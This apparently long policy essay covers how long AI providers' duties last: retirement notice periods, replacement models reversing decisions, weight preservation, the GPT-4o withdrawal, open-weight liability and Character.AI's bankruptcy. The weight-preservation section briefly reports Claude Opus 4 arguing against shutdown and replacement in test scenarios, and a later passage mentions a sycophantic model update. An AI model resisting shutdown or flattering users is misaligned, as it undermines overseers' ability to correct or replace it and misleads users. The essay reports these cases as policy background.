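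If the maker's ten-year liability period restarted whenever a customer found a new use, customers could extend it indefinitely. Reassessing the system is more reasonable, and the EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to do this for the most advanced models. But a new assessment does not give victims more time to claim. If the lecturers had started using the suspicion scores to decide marks in 2037, a student harmed by this in 2039 would have no claim against the company under the directive.

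## What is owed when a provider retires a model?

A company that builds its product on a hosted model does not control how long the model stays available. When the provider retires it, the company has to switch to another one, and if the product is high-risk, the switch may require a new assessment. The provider can shut the model down in a day, so the company's main protection is advance notice.

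### Notice, dates and replacements

When providers announce a retirement date, they usually recommend a replacement. Any product that still depends on the old model fails on that date.

How much notice customers get depends on the provider. Anthropic promises 60 days for every publicly released model, while OpenAI can withdraw preview models, which it offers for early testing, with as little as two weeks' notice. As of May 2026, Google's *Model versions* sets no minimum notice period. Google announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access to the old model a month before that date.

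| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days, to 30 November 2026 |
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | GPT-5: 6 months, to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: 3 months, to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, preview models | None fixed; can be 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview: 88 days, to 1 February 2027 |
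| Google, stable models | None fixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: 6 months from the latest change of date, to 15 March 2027 |

Providers can change these policies. In 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice for most models and guaranteed that each new one would stay available for at least a year. It has set six retirement dates since December 2025, each 60 to 62 days after the announcement. It still lists an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release, but labels those dates tentative. Google has also become less definite. In an earlier version of Google's *Model versions*, stable models typically had a retirement date on the day of release.

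Providers can also depart from their own policies. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions on 14 January 2027, giving half the six months' notice it promises for generally available models. The policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in its notice. Versions of GPT-4o that customers have trained on their own data will stop working on the same day. OpenAI will close its self-service tool for training new ones eight days earlier.

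The retirement date also depends on where the customer buys access. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 on its own platforms on 20 April 2026, but existing Google Cloud customers could use it until 23 August, according to Google's *Partner model deprecations*. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them and not to rely on an email.

The replacement a provider recommends may be no use to a particular customer. In a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app explains that it must process its data in Canada. Google was about to withdraw Gemini 2.5 Flash from normal service, on 20 October 2026 according to its email or 16 October according to its documentation. The replacements it recommended seemed to run only in the US, the EU or on servers anywhere in the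 world. The developer asked whether Google's extended access scheme would keep the old model running in Canada until a replacement was available there. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, became available for processing in Canada on 9 November, almost three weeks after the later withdrawal date.

### How long hosted models last

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) recalculates the results of Siddiqui's earlier census of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than 24 months.

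The census does not cover every retirement. Its release dates may not be the days when customers could first use each model on each platform, and it includes a planned retirement date that Google later moved by four days. It also excludes models still in service, so the typical lifespan of all hosted models is probably longer than that of the models it counts.

Even two years is short compared with the life of many products. The triage tool in the earlier example was meant to receive updates for eight years. If it had run on hosted models that each lasted 16.45 months after the maker adopted them, the maker would have had to replace the model five times.

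### Whether the replacement makes the same decisions

A new model can be better on average and still decide many individual cases differently. Siddiqui gave four open-weight models the same 50 cases to approve or decline. Each model judged every case three times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. Ku later paired the models' results to match the replacements that Groq, which hosts other developers' models, recommended. Groq recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as one replacement for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

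GPT-OSS 120B reversed 19 of the 50 decisions. Llama had approved 23 cases, while GPT-OSS approved 6. In 18 of the 19 reversals, an approval became a refusal, so if the cases had been real, nearly everyone affected would have lost something the old model would have granted.

Ku chose this comparison after the results existed, and the models had run under different settings. The Llama models could write at most 120 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, while the GPT-OSS models could write 900 and had a setting for brief reasoning. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the settings. This matters less to a customer, who often has to change settings along with the model. With only 50 cases, the true reversal rate could be from about 26% to 52%. Random variation explains few of the reversals, because repeated runs disagreed in only 4 of the 200 combinations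 of model and case. The test does not show which model was right when they disagreed.

Groq's replacement for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, reversed 32 of that model's 50 decisions. This is weaker evidence, because the old model had approved 49 of the 50 cases and almost any stricter model would have reversed many of them.

Customers therefore need time to test a replacement on their own cases. Suppose a hospital's triage software uses a hosted model, and the hospital starts running the replacement alongside it on the day the retirement is announced. At 100 patients a day, it collects 6,000 rankings during a 60-day notice period. If clinicians check them all and find no faults, they can rule out a fault rate above 1 in 2,000. If they check 5% and find none, they can rule out only a rate above 1 in 100. With six months' notice, the figures would be about 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 300. Testing on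 stored cases with known outcomes would be faster, but the software's maker may also need time for a new legal assessment.

The maker could owe its customers more notice than it receives. If it cannot find a suitable replacement and has to withdraw the tool, EU law may require it to warn hospitals six months ahead, even though it might have had only 60 days' notice of the model's retirement.

### Why documents cannot replace the model

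Suppose the recruitment tool that rejected a woman in June 2030 had run on a hosted model, and the provider retired that model in early 2031, a few months before she complained. Even if the employer had kept the log with her score, finding out whether her parental leave had lowered it would mean resubmitting her CV without the gap to the same model under the same settings. If nobody ran that test before the model was retired, no document contains the result.

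Ku and Siddiqui point out that the AI Act's rules on keeping documents and logs do not require anyone to keep the model itself available. A replacement model is a poor substitute because it may reverse the decision for reasons unrelated to parental leave.

An explanation the old model wrote at the time helps only a little. In 38 of 100 combinations of model and case, the Llama models made the same decision all three times but worded their reasons differently. The explanation on file is therefore only one of several the model could have produced. This does not prove that any of them was wrong, since different words can express the same reason.

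A company that receives notice can save some of the evidence that would otherwise be lost by rerunning its most important cases with one detail changed, such as a gap in employment or an applicant's age, and keeping the answers. However, this covers only the questions that somebody thinks to ask before the retirement date. Ku and Siddiqui propose a standard package of evidence for companies to preserve, starting when each decision is made. They add that a model's version name is not enough to identify it later, because one platform can still offer a version that another has shut down.

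### Preserving the weights

A provider can run a retired model again if it keeps the weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic deprecates a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and preserve the transcripts, but it does not promise to act on those preferences.

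Anthropic gives four reasons for these steps:

- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Retirement may create a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and replaced, and when it had no other options, it resorted to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors".
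- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic describes this reason as the most speculative.

To reduce the safety risk, Anthropic proposes handling retirements in ways that models are less likely to find concerning, as well as training models to respond better. It cites no experiment showing that preserving weights or interviewing models changes their behaviour.

In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its retirement were generally neutral and included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for those users.

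The company did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its chat service can still use the model, and developers can request access. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to post weekly essays for at least three months, which staff would review but not edit. The company acknowledges that the context, and a model's trust in the process and in Anthropic, can bias its answers in such interviews. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

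The preserved weights are the most useful part of the commitment for someone harmed by an old model's decision, because an expert could use them to rerun the decision if the original settings and instructions had also survived. But the commitment gives outsiders no right to a rerun, and it may end if the company closes.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users objected, and OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some of these subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as developing creative ideas. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman assured users they would get ample notice of any future retirement.

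On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Businesses and schools could use it inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can send requests to the model from their own software until January 2027, eleven months after ordinary subscribers lost it. OpenAI's published minimum notice periods apply to these developers, not to people who use ChatGPT.

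Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, by its estimate about 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day. Only paying subscribers could select the model, so that percentage understates its popularity among people who had a choice. Some users had formed close attachments to it. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

Many of these users found the newest model, GPT-5.2, a poor substitute, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. More notice would have given them time to adjust, but not an equivalent model, because OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour on purpose.

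### The case for and against keeping models longer

Longer availability helps customers whose products are slow to retest, and it lets researchers check claims about older models. Narayanan and Kapoor could challenge the finding that GPT-4 had become worse at identifying primes only because OpenAI still offered both the March and June 2023 versions. Investigators need similar access to test a disputed decision.

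The main argument against keeping retired models available is cost. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. It currently lists 16 active models, 15 of which have an earliest retirement date in 2027 and so probably came out in 2026. If it continued at that pace and kept every model available for ten years, it would eventually be running about 150 at once.

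Keeping an old model available also keeps its older safeguards in use. If the guardrails in GPT-5.2 work, each extra month of GPT-4o left some vulnerable users with less protection. Losing the model suddenly may have hurt some of the same people, and without data on both harms it is hard to say which was greater. Newer models are not always safer, as OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025 showed.

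These objections apply mainly to keeping every old model open to everyone. A researcher or court-appointed expert can wait a day while the provider loads stored weights onto a server, and the provider can limit access to people with a good reason. Anthropic does something close to this by offering developers access to Opus 3 on request. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. Under that arrangement, the customer who wants the model pays to keep it running.

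Longer notice would cost providers even less. Extending it from two months to six would add at most four months to a model's life, about a quarter of the census median. If the provider already knows when it will retire a model, it can announce the date four months earlier at almost no cost. A provider has good reason to withdraw a model faster if the model has a serious safety problem, but usually not because a better one has arrived.

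### Harm that continues after withdrawal

Retiring a system stops it from making new decisions, but people may still suffer from the old ones. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title term for what remains in an organisation after it withdraws an AI system, such as wrong entries in its files, habits formed around the software, staff who have lost the skill to judge cases themselves, and victims who have received no remedy.

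Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit applications. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. Frimpong, drawing on a parliamentary inquiry and an Amnesty International report, writes that the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. They often demanded repayments of tens of thousands of euros, which drove families into debt and bankruptcy. This also led youth-protection services to remove children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases.

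The government resigned in January 2021, more than a year after the algorithm was last used. Official reports from 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The algorithm does not account for all of this harm, because it only flagged applications. Officials made the accusations and demanded the money, so fixing or deleting the algorithm would not have repaid anyone.

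Wrong results can also spread through an organisation's records. If staff copy a mistaken fraud warning into a family's file, colleagues may rely on it years later without knowing that it came from a system their employer has abandoned. A new model trained on those files could learn the same error.

The evidence for such lasting effects is uneven. Frimpong also discusses a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it marked down women's CVs. No independently verified account shows whether the tool influenced the company's hiring afterwards, so Frimpong treats a lasting effect in that case as plausible but unproven.

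To deal with these effects, Frimpong proposes a decommissioning checklist. An organisation that withdraws a system would have to produce evidence, which an auditor could check, that it had done five things:

- preserved a record of the decisions the system influenced
- reviewed what went wrong
- repaired the harm
- given people a way to challenge decisions about them
- decided who remains responsible after the withdrawal

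An employer retiring the recruitment tool would therefore save a list of the applicants it had ranked before the logs were lost. If the review found that the tool had marked down parents, the employer would contact the parents it had rejected, reconsider them where possible, and name someone to handle later complaints. The maker would have to help, because only it can identify the faulty versions and the other employers that used them.

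The list of rejected parents would identify people who might sue. Frimpong observes that organisations often avoid assigning blame for a failed system because of the legal risk. The paper therefore concludes that organisations are likely to adopt the checklist only if regulators or purchasing contracts require it and the law protects staff who report problems.

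## Who carries the obligations when the developer has lost control or closed?

A developer that no longer exists cannot repair harm or answer complaints about its old systems, and a bankrupt one may have no staff or money to do so. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot correct the copies other people hold. The law may still impose obligations on bankrupt developers and on those that have published weights.

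### What an open-weight developer can still do

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in January 2027, and in 2029 a researcher finds that a certain way of asking makes the model recommend dangerous drug doses. The developer can still put a warning on the download page, publish a corrected version and report any injuries it hears about. It can also email the companies that host the model for paying customers. They control their own copies and can quickly switch customers to the corrected version, so alerting them might protect many of the model's users.

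A developer cannot control copies of its model on other people's machines. If it takes down the download page, anyone who has the weights can post them again. People can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals. A duty to monitor every use or withdraw every copy is therefore impossible to carry out from the start, however long it legally lasts.

A developer can issue warnings and corrected versions for as long as it exists. These cost far less than a recall, though someone still has to write and test the fix. Announcing a fix can also help attackers exploit copies that nobody updates, a danger the PHP maintainers also faced.

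### How EU law treats open releases

The European Union's liability directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts an open-source model as a hobby owes nothing under it. But the directive does cover software that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business, so a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid hosting service would probably be liable for defects. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but such a disclaimer has no effect against an injured person.

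A developer's liability depends largely on whether it still controls the copies of its system. Allowing someone else's changes counts as control, so a developer could in theory be liable for any defect that others introduce under its open licence. Courts may hesitate to hold it liable for those defects, since it has no say in any particular change.

An open-weight developer can also supply updates but cannot install them. If it has published a fix, it is in a similar position to the triage tool's provider when a hospital ignores an update. If it knew about the flaw and published nothing, its defence is much weaker.

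Companies that build on an open model take on liability of their own. A company that substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer. A company that sells a product containing the unmodified model also counts as one, and is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own code. A patient injured by a commercial medical app can therefore sue the app's maker even if a hobbyist made the model inside, but may have nobody to sue if the injury came from a modified copy that a stranger shared for free.

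According to the European Commission, the AI Act exempts the developers of some open general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer must not make money from it. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

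The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate other models that are just as capable. Developers of all these models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and misuse, even if the weights are public.

If the Commission designated an open model after its release, the developer could keep testing its own copy and reporting incidents, but it could do little about copies people had already downloaded. Developers of open models therefore have to do most of the work of reducing risk before release.

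Someone who removes a model's safeguards with a little extra training usually does not become its provider, because the change uses far less than the threshold of a third of the original computing power. If that person posts the altered copy online, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models remain with the original developer, even though it cannot withdraw the copy.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

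Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to AI characters, some of which have posed as therapists. Families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots pushed their children towards suicide or self-harm, and it settled several of the cases. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

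Character.AI had been looking for a buyer for more than a year. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a bank approached about 28 parties for the company. They liked the product and its engaged users, but the lawsuits and regulators put most of them off. Bankruptcy offered a way around this problem, because a court can approve a sale that frees the assets from claims against the seller. Character.AI asked for such a sale "to the fullest extent authorized" by law, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

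Character.AI's bankruptcy auction produced two deals. Disney is paying $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology, without the app or its chats. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November, bid over $32 million for the app, the brand, the models and user accounts. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that bid is cash and that Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month. A judge will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December 2026.

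*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the buyer's obligations. It describes the contract the buyer signed on 16 November, when its bid was $10 million, so the final terms may differ. The contract requires a court order protecting the buyer from liability for earlier chats. It also contains promises by Character.AI about users' consent and age checks, but these lapse when the sale closes. The buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after that.

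| Item | Does it pass to the buyer? |
|---|---|
| App, brand and AI models | Yes |
| 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure | Yes |
| Adults' accounts and chats | Yes, without asking them for consent again |
| Accounts and data of users under 18 | No, according to Character.AI |
| Character.AI's privacy promises | Not under the November contract |
| Liability for chats before the sale | No, if the court agrees |
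| Liability for chats after the sale | Yes, because the buyer will be running the app |

The plan to sell users' chats caused the most opposition. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), 42 attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data. At the time, the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Under Character.AI's privacy policy, the company did not sell personal information for money. But the policy also allowed it to disclose information in a sale of its assets, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such policies.

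After the auction, Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts or data of under-18s would go to the buyer, and that the buyer was committed to maintaining its privacy standards. The exclusion may miss children who gave a false age. As worded, it also does not protect a 19-year-old who confided in a chatbot at 15. The attorneys general want the court to exclude chats that people wrote as minors. A condition in the court's order would protect users better than a company announcement.

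Deleting the chats may not be enough either. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) points out that Character.AI trained its models on users' conversations, and that people can sometimes recover personal details from a trained model. In two earlier cases, the US Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models they had built with improperly obtained data. The attorneys general cited such cases when they asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive chats from the sale. If the court ordered the models destroyed, victims could lose evidence they need unless someone kept a sealed copy.

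People with claims over earlier chats would have to rely on whatever money the bankrupt company has left. The two deals are worth $44.7 million in cash, and Disney had already paid $7.5 million of that before the filing. The total is less than the company's debts, and the company must also pay for the bankruptcy and for running the app until the sale closes. Secured lenders normally get paid before people with injury claims.

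A person whose harm has not yet appeared when a company goes bankrupt has no claim to file then, but may later be able to sue the buyer of the company's assets. Davis Wright Tremaine (2012), a law firm, describes the case of Ms Frederico, who was injured after the bankrupt vehicle maker Grumman Olson had sold its assets to another company. The bankruptcy court refused to block her lawsuit against the buyer because she could not have objected to the sale.

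That ruling let her sue, but she still had to show that the buyer had inherited the seller's liabilities. West writes in *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* that this can happen in American law if the buyer agreed to take them on, if the two companies in effect merged, or if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller. Someone who discovers in 2028 that a Character.AI chat harmed them could point out that the buyer runs the same app under the same name, and the buyer could reply that it has different owners.

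If buyers were not protected from old claims, Character.AI might have found no buyer for its app, leaving less money for the families and other creditors. But this protection also lets a product with a bad safety record stay in use while its past victims go partly unpaid. A court could reduce this problem by approving the sale only if the buyer accepts future safety and privacy duties, even if that lowers the price.

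### Second Sight's retinal implants

Character.AI's app attracted a buyer because it still had millions of users. Second Sight's Argus II, an implant that gave blind people a crude form of vision, had only about 350 users. Second Sight assured patients that it would keep supporting them, but discontinued the device in 2019 to work on a brain implant, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software*.

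Second Sight then came close to bankruptcy. When one patient's video processor broke in November 2020, he had to find a refurbished one himself by asking other people for help. Fierce Biotech reports that the company later stopped offering repairs, though it still had a few external parts and gave doctors "virtual support". Ross Doerr, another patient, told Science Friday he had learned that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise". Second Sight survived and planned a merger with a drug company, so patients lost support while the company still existed.

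Most of these accounts draw on a single investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum, but they agree that the company stopped repairing devices that were still in people's eyes. A remedy that applied only in bankruptcy would not have helped these patients. The six months' notice that EU law now requires for some medical devices would have given the patients time to look for spare parts, but it would not have obliged anyone to make those parts.

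### Providing for a company's closure

Suppose the maker of the triage tool in the earlier example closes on 1 March 2034, five years after release. Three years of promised fixes, five years of record-keeping and at least five years of possible liability remain. On 10 May the tool wrongly assesses the man with chest pain.

EU law partly covers what happens when an AI provider closes. Under the AI Act, each member state must decide how a bankrupt provider's documents will stay available to the authorities for the full ten years. Under the product liability directive, an injured person can sue the importer or the maker's EU representative if the maker was based outside the EU. If the fault lay in another company's model, they can sue that company. But if a single EU company built the whole AI tool, they may have nobody else to sue under the directive. Medical-device makers must have enough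 financial cover for their potential liability, but the rule does not expressly require the cover to continue after they close.

Article 8(5) of the directive allows but does not require member states to set up schemes that compensate people who cannot recover their losses because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. The money should preferably not come from taxpayers. These schemes would pay for injuries, not for fixes or monitoring.

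A levy on AI sales could fund compensation when a developer has closed. In a hypothetical industry with yearly sales of €10 billion, paying €200,000 each to 100 people a year would require a levy of 0.2%. British travel firms have long paid £2.50 per passenger into a fund that protects customers when a holiday company fails. A flat charge is simple to collect, but it makes careful companies pay for the failures of careless ones.

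Many liability policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, so if a company closes and stops paying premiums, later claims are uninsured. "Run-off" insurance covers them. Solicitors' firms in England and Wales must have six years of it when they close, and insurers typically charge around three times the last annual premium for it.

If the triage company had been paying €100,000 a year for insurance, six years of cover might cost €300,000 and last until March 2040. The cover would last long enough for the man, who can sue until January 2039, but not for someone whose injury stays hidden until 2045. The company would also have to find the €300,000 just as it was running out of money, so collecting the premium in advance would be safer.

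Run-off insurance pays only if the closed company is liable. If an attacker discovers a new flaw in 2036 and uses it to injure someone, the company could argue that the flaw became dangerous only after it had lost the ability to send updates. A compensation scheme could cover the injury even if the company was not liable.

A maker can place its code and weights in escrow with an independent company, which releases them to customers if the maker closes or stops providing support. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which costs about €3 a month to store at typical cloud prices. The escrow company's fee might be a few thousand euros a year, or more if it checks that the deposited system runs.

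If the model, its settings and its test cases were held in escrow, another company could keep repairing the tool, and an expert could rerun the decision that harmed the man. Escrow does not pay for that work or compensate anyone. Besides the designs for their devices, Second Sight's patients would have needed a manufacturer willing to make a few hundred parts and probably a regulator's approval. Escrow can also conflict with privacy, since a deposited copy of Character.AI's models might preserve information that the company should have deleted.

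The triage company could set money aside in advance for its promised fixes. American nuclear operators must show that they will have enough money to decommission their reactors, usually by paying into a trust fund that they cannot spend on anything else. If support costs €300,000 a year, the last three of the company's eight years of support need €900,000. With 20 hospitals as customers, the company would have to collect €9,000 a year from each during the first five years. If it closed after two years, the fund would hold only €360,000 to cover six years of fixes. A bank guarantee could make up the difference, but a young company might struggle to pay for one.

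Even nuclear decommissioning funds can fall short, and in 2020 the British government added about £5 billion to the fund for one group of ageing power stations. Nuclear operators know that every reactor will need dismantling, whereas an AI company may cause no injuries or thousands. A fund therefore suits predictable work, such as fixes and record-keeping. Insurance is better suited to compensation because it can spread the risk across many companies. A fund for fixes is also of little use unless somebody has the authority to spend the money and can get the necessary code from escrow.

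A hobbyist who publishes an open model has no sales revenue to pay a premium or a levy. A national scheme could instead collect money from companies that sell hosting or products based on open models, although it would need its own legal basis to cover software that the directive excludes. These models don't need escrow because their weights are already public. If the developer disappears, any company with enough skill can keep repairing the model, but no company is obliged to do so.

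## What rule should set the length?

EU law already sets end dates in three ways. Providers of high-risk AI systems must keep documents for ten years. Software makers must supply security fixes for roughly as long as people can expect to use the product. Manufacturers can be liable for a missing safety update only while they can supply one.

A legislator who wanted to give the AI Act's monitoring duty a clear end could copy any of these rules or choose a less familiar one. Monitoring could last as long as anyone uses the system. The provider's permission to supply the system could expire unless new evidence supports renewing it. Or monitoring could become lighter over time but return to full strength after an incident, an update or a new use.

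### A fixed term

With a fixed term, everyone knows from the day of release when the obligations end. The provider can budget for them, and an authority can enforce them without arguing about how long such products last. The provider also can't shorten the period by predicting a short life for its product.

Campaigners and companies have both asked for fixed terms, but for opposite purposes. Privacy International's *Our position on the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* lists the Act's five-year minimum among the points the group had promoted. That minimum protects customers from a maker that would otherwise stop support after two years. A German industry paper, *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*, calls for a limit on how long makers must support business products free of charge, which would protect makers when a customer keeps a machine for twenty years.

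Any single number of years will be wrong for many products. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, called five years of updates insufficient because refrigerators and washing machines last much longer. The lifespans of AI products vary at least as much. Half of the retired hosted models in Siddiqui's census had lasted less than 17 months, while a hospital may keep a tool for eight years. In the earlier example, a five-year monitoring duty on the triage tool's provider would have ended on 1 March 2034, ten weeks before the tool gave the man with chest pain a low priority.

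Legislators can reduce this problem by setting different terms for different kinds of product, or by using the term only as a minimum. But a term chosen before release does not change if a system becomes more dangerous in the term's last year or the year after.

### The expected time in use

*The Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, asked for security fixes throughout a product's expected lifespan, instead of the five-year maximum that the European Commission had first proposed. Legislators largely agreed, and BEUC's *Connected devices to become more cybersecure* (2023) welcomed the resulting link between updates and expected lifespan. Under this rule, a machine that users reasonably expect to last ten years gets about ten years of protection, and nobody has to find one number that suits both a phone app and a factory robot.

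If the monitoring period depends on the provider's prediction of how long customers will use a tool, the provider can save money by predicting a short time. Authorities can check the prediction against how long customers kept earlier versions, but a new kind of AI tool has none. A law could require the provider to extend the period if many customers are still using the tool a year before monitoring is due to end.

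ZVEI (2026), which represents Germany's electrical and digital industry, wants the law to separate physical from digital lifetimes when manufacturers set support periods for business products, because many industrial machines last more than ten years. The distinction makes sense for a hospital scanner that works for fifteen years but contains an AI model that is out of date after four. But it would leave patients unprotected for eleven years unless the hospital could replace the model or switch it off while keeping the scanner. A manufacturer that wants a shorter digital lifetime should therefore have to design the machine to allow either.

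### As long as the provider keeps control

If a duty is tied to control, a company never has to do something it can't. It has to monitor a system's outputs if it can see them and correct faults if it can send updates. EU legislators chose this approach for liability.

If the rule were applied to monitoring, it would reward companies for giving up control, as it does in liability law. A provider that no longer wanted to monitor a hosted model could publish the weights, which would lead to more copies of the model and leave the public less protected from it.

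The law could set conditions on giving up control of a system. The provider might first have to carry out a final assessment, warn its customers and give them whatever they need to monitor the system themselves. A minimum period would also stop a company from escaping its obligations in the first year.

A company can also lose some powers over a model and keep others, so each duty could last as long as the company has the power needed to carry it out. A developer that can no longer correct a model might still have to warn people about it. However, control alone is too broad a test for retired models. Anthropic keeps full control of those whose weights it preserves, but there is nothing to monitor if nobody is using them.

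### As long as anyone uses the system

One reason to monitor a system for as long as it is in use is that a triage tool that misjudges a patient does as much harm in its eleventh year as in its first. vzbv made a similar case for security fixes after the Cyber Resilience Act negotiations. It could not understand why manufacturers don't have to provide updates for a product's entire lifetime, and suspected that politicians had given in to pressure from them. The AI Act doesn't define "lifetime", but the more natural reading is also that monitoring lasts as long as the system is in use.

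Under this rule, a single customer can keep the duty in force. Suppose monitoring costs €150,000 a year and only one hospital still uses the tool, on 100 patients a day. Monitoring then costs the provider about €4 per patient, compared with about 20 cents if twenty such hospitals used the tool. The provider would have to charge that hospital far more or collect the money from all its customers in advance.

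As with security fixes, a provider can often avoid this by giving the last customers a free replacement. It can also do less monitoring as the number of users falls, since the AI Act requires only proportionate effort. But a provider cannot offer a replacement to users it cannot find, and it may never learn that the last of them has stopped using the system.

### A permission that expires

Under the rules discussed so far, a company can keep supplying a system unless somebody shows that something is wrong. If permission expires, the provider has to show that the system still works, so a lack of evidence counts against the provider instead of the patients. Such evidence is often missing. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a review that gave 1,012 FDA device summaries an average transparency score of 3.3 out of 17.

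One proposal is to license clinical AI in a similar way to doctors. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether regulators should do this. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how it would work. A generative AI system would first have to pass technical tests and a supervised pilot at an accredited centre. Every year, it would take an updated set of tests, and a licensing board would review its clinical performance. The board could place the system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence, and a public database would list the models it had disciplined.

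According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter also support licensing, especially for clinical AI that plans and carries out tasks without supervision.

A yearly test suits a doctor, who changes little in a year, but a model updated as often as GPT-4o would change about five times between tests. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that a robot that keeps learning may differ substantially from the one inspected 90 days earlier. It would therefore make a robot's authorisation depend on current performance data and lapse when the data no longer support it. This rule could act much faster than a fixed renewal date, but customers would need a fallback. In a care home that uses a robot to deliver meals, one of the proposal's examples, someone would have to take over deliveries as soon as the authorisation lapsed.

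*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes giving each deployment a digital certificate with an expiry date, which hospitals and insurers could check. An authority could withdraw the certificate after a serious incident, or if the system changed beyond its approved scope. Insurers would enforce the scheme by refusing to cover uncertified systems. The paper doesn't specify how long a certificate should last, and it reports no trial. Its central formula also needs correcting, because it requires a system to score above a threshold on five measures, one of which is the probability and severity of harm. As written, a more dangerous system would pass more easily.

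The dispute over medical device certificates in the EU is the best test of support for expiring permissions. These certificates now last at most five years. The Commission's proposed reform would generally remove that limit, according to a UK government summary, though the body that issues a certificate could still set an end date for good reason. Periodic reviews and audits would continue. Osborne Clarke says a certificate would remain valid unless the issuing body made a reasoned decision to limit, suspend or withdraw it. The European Parliament plans to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

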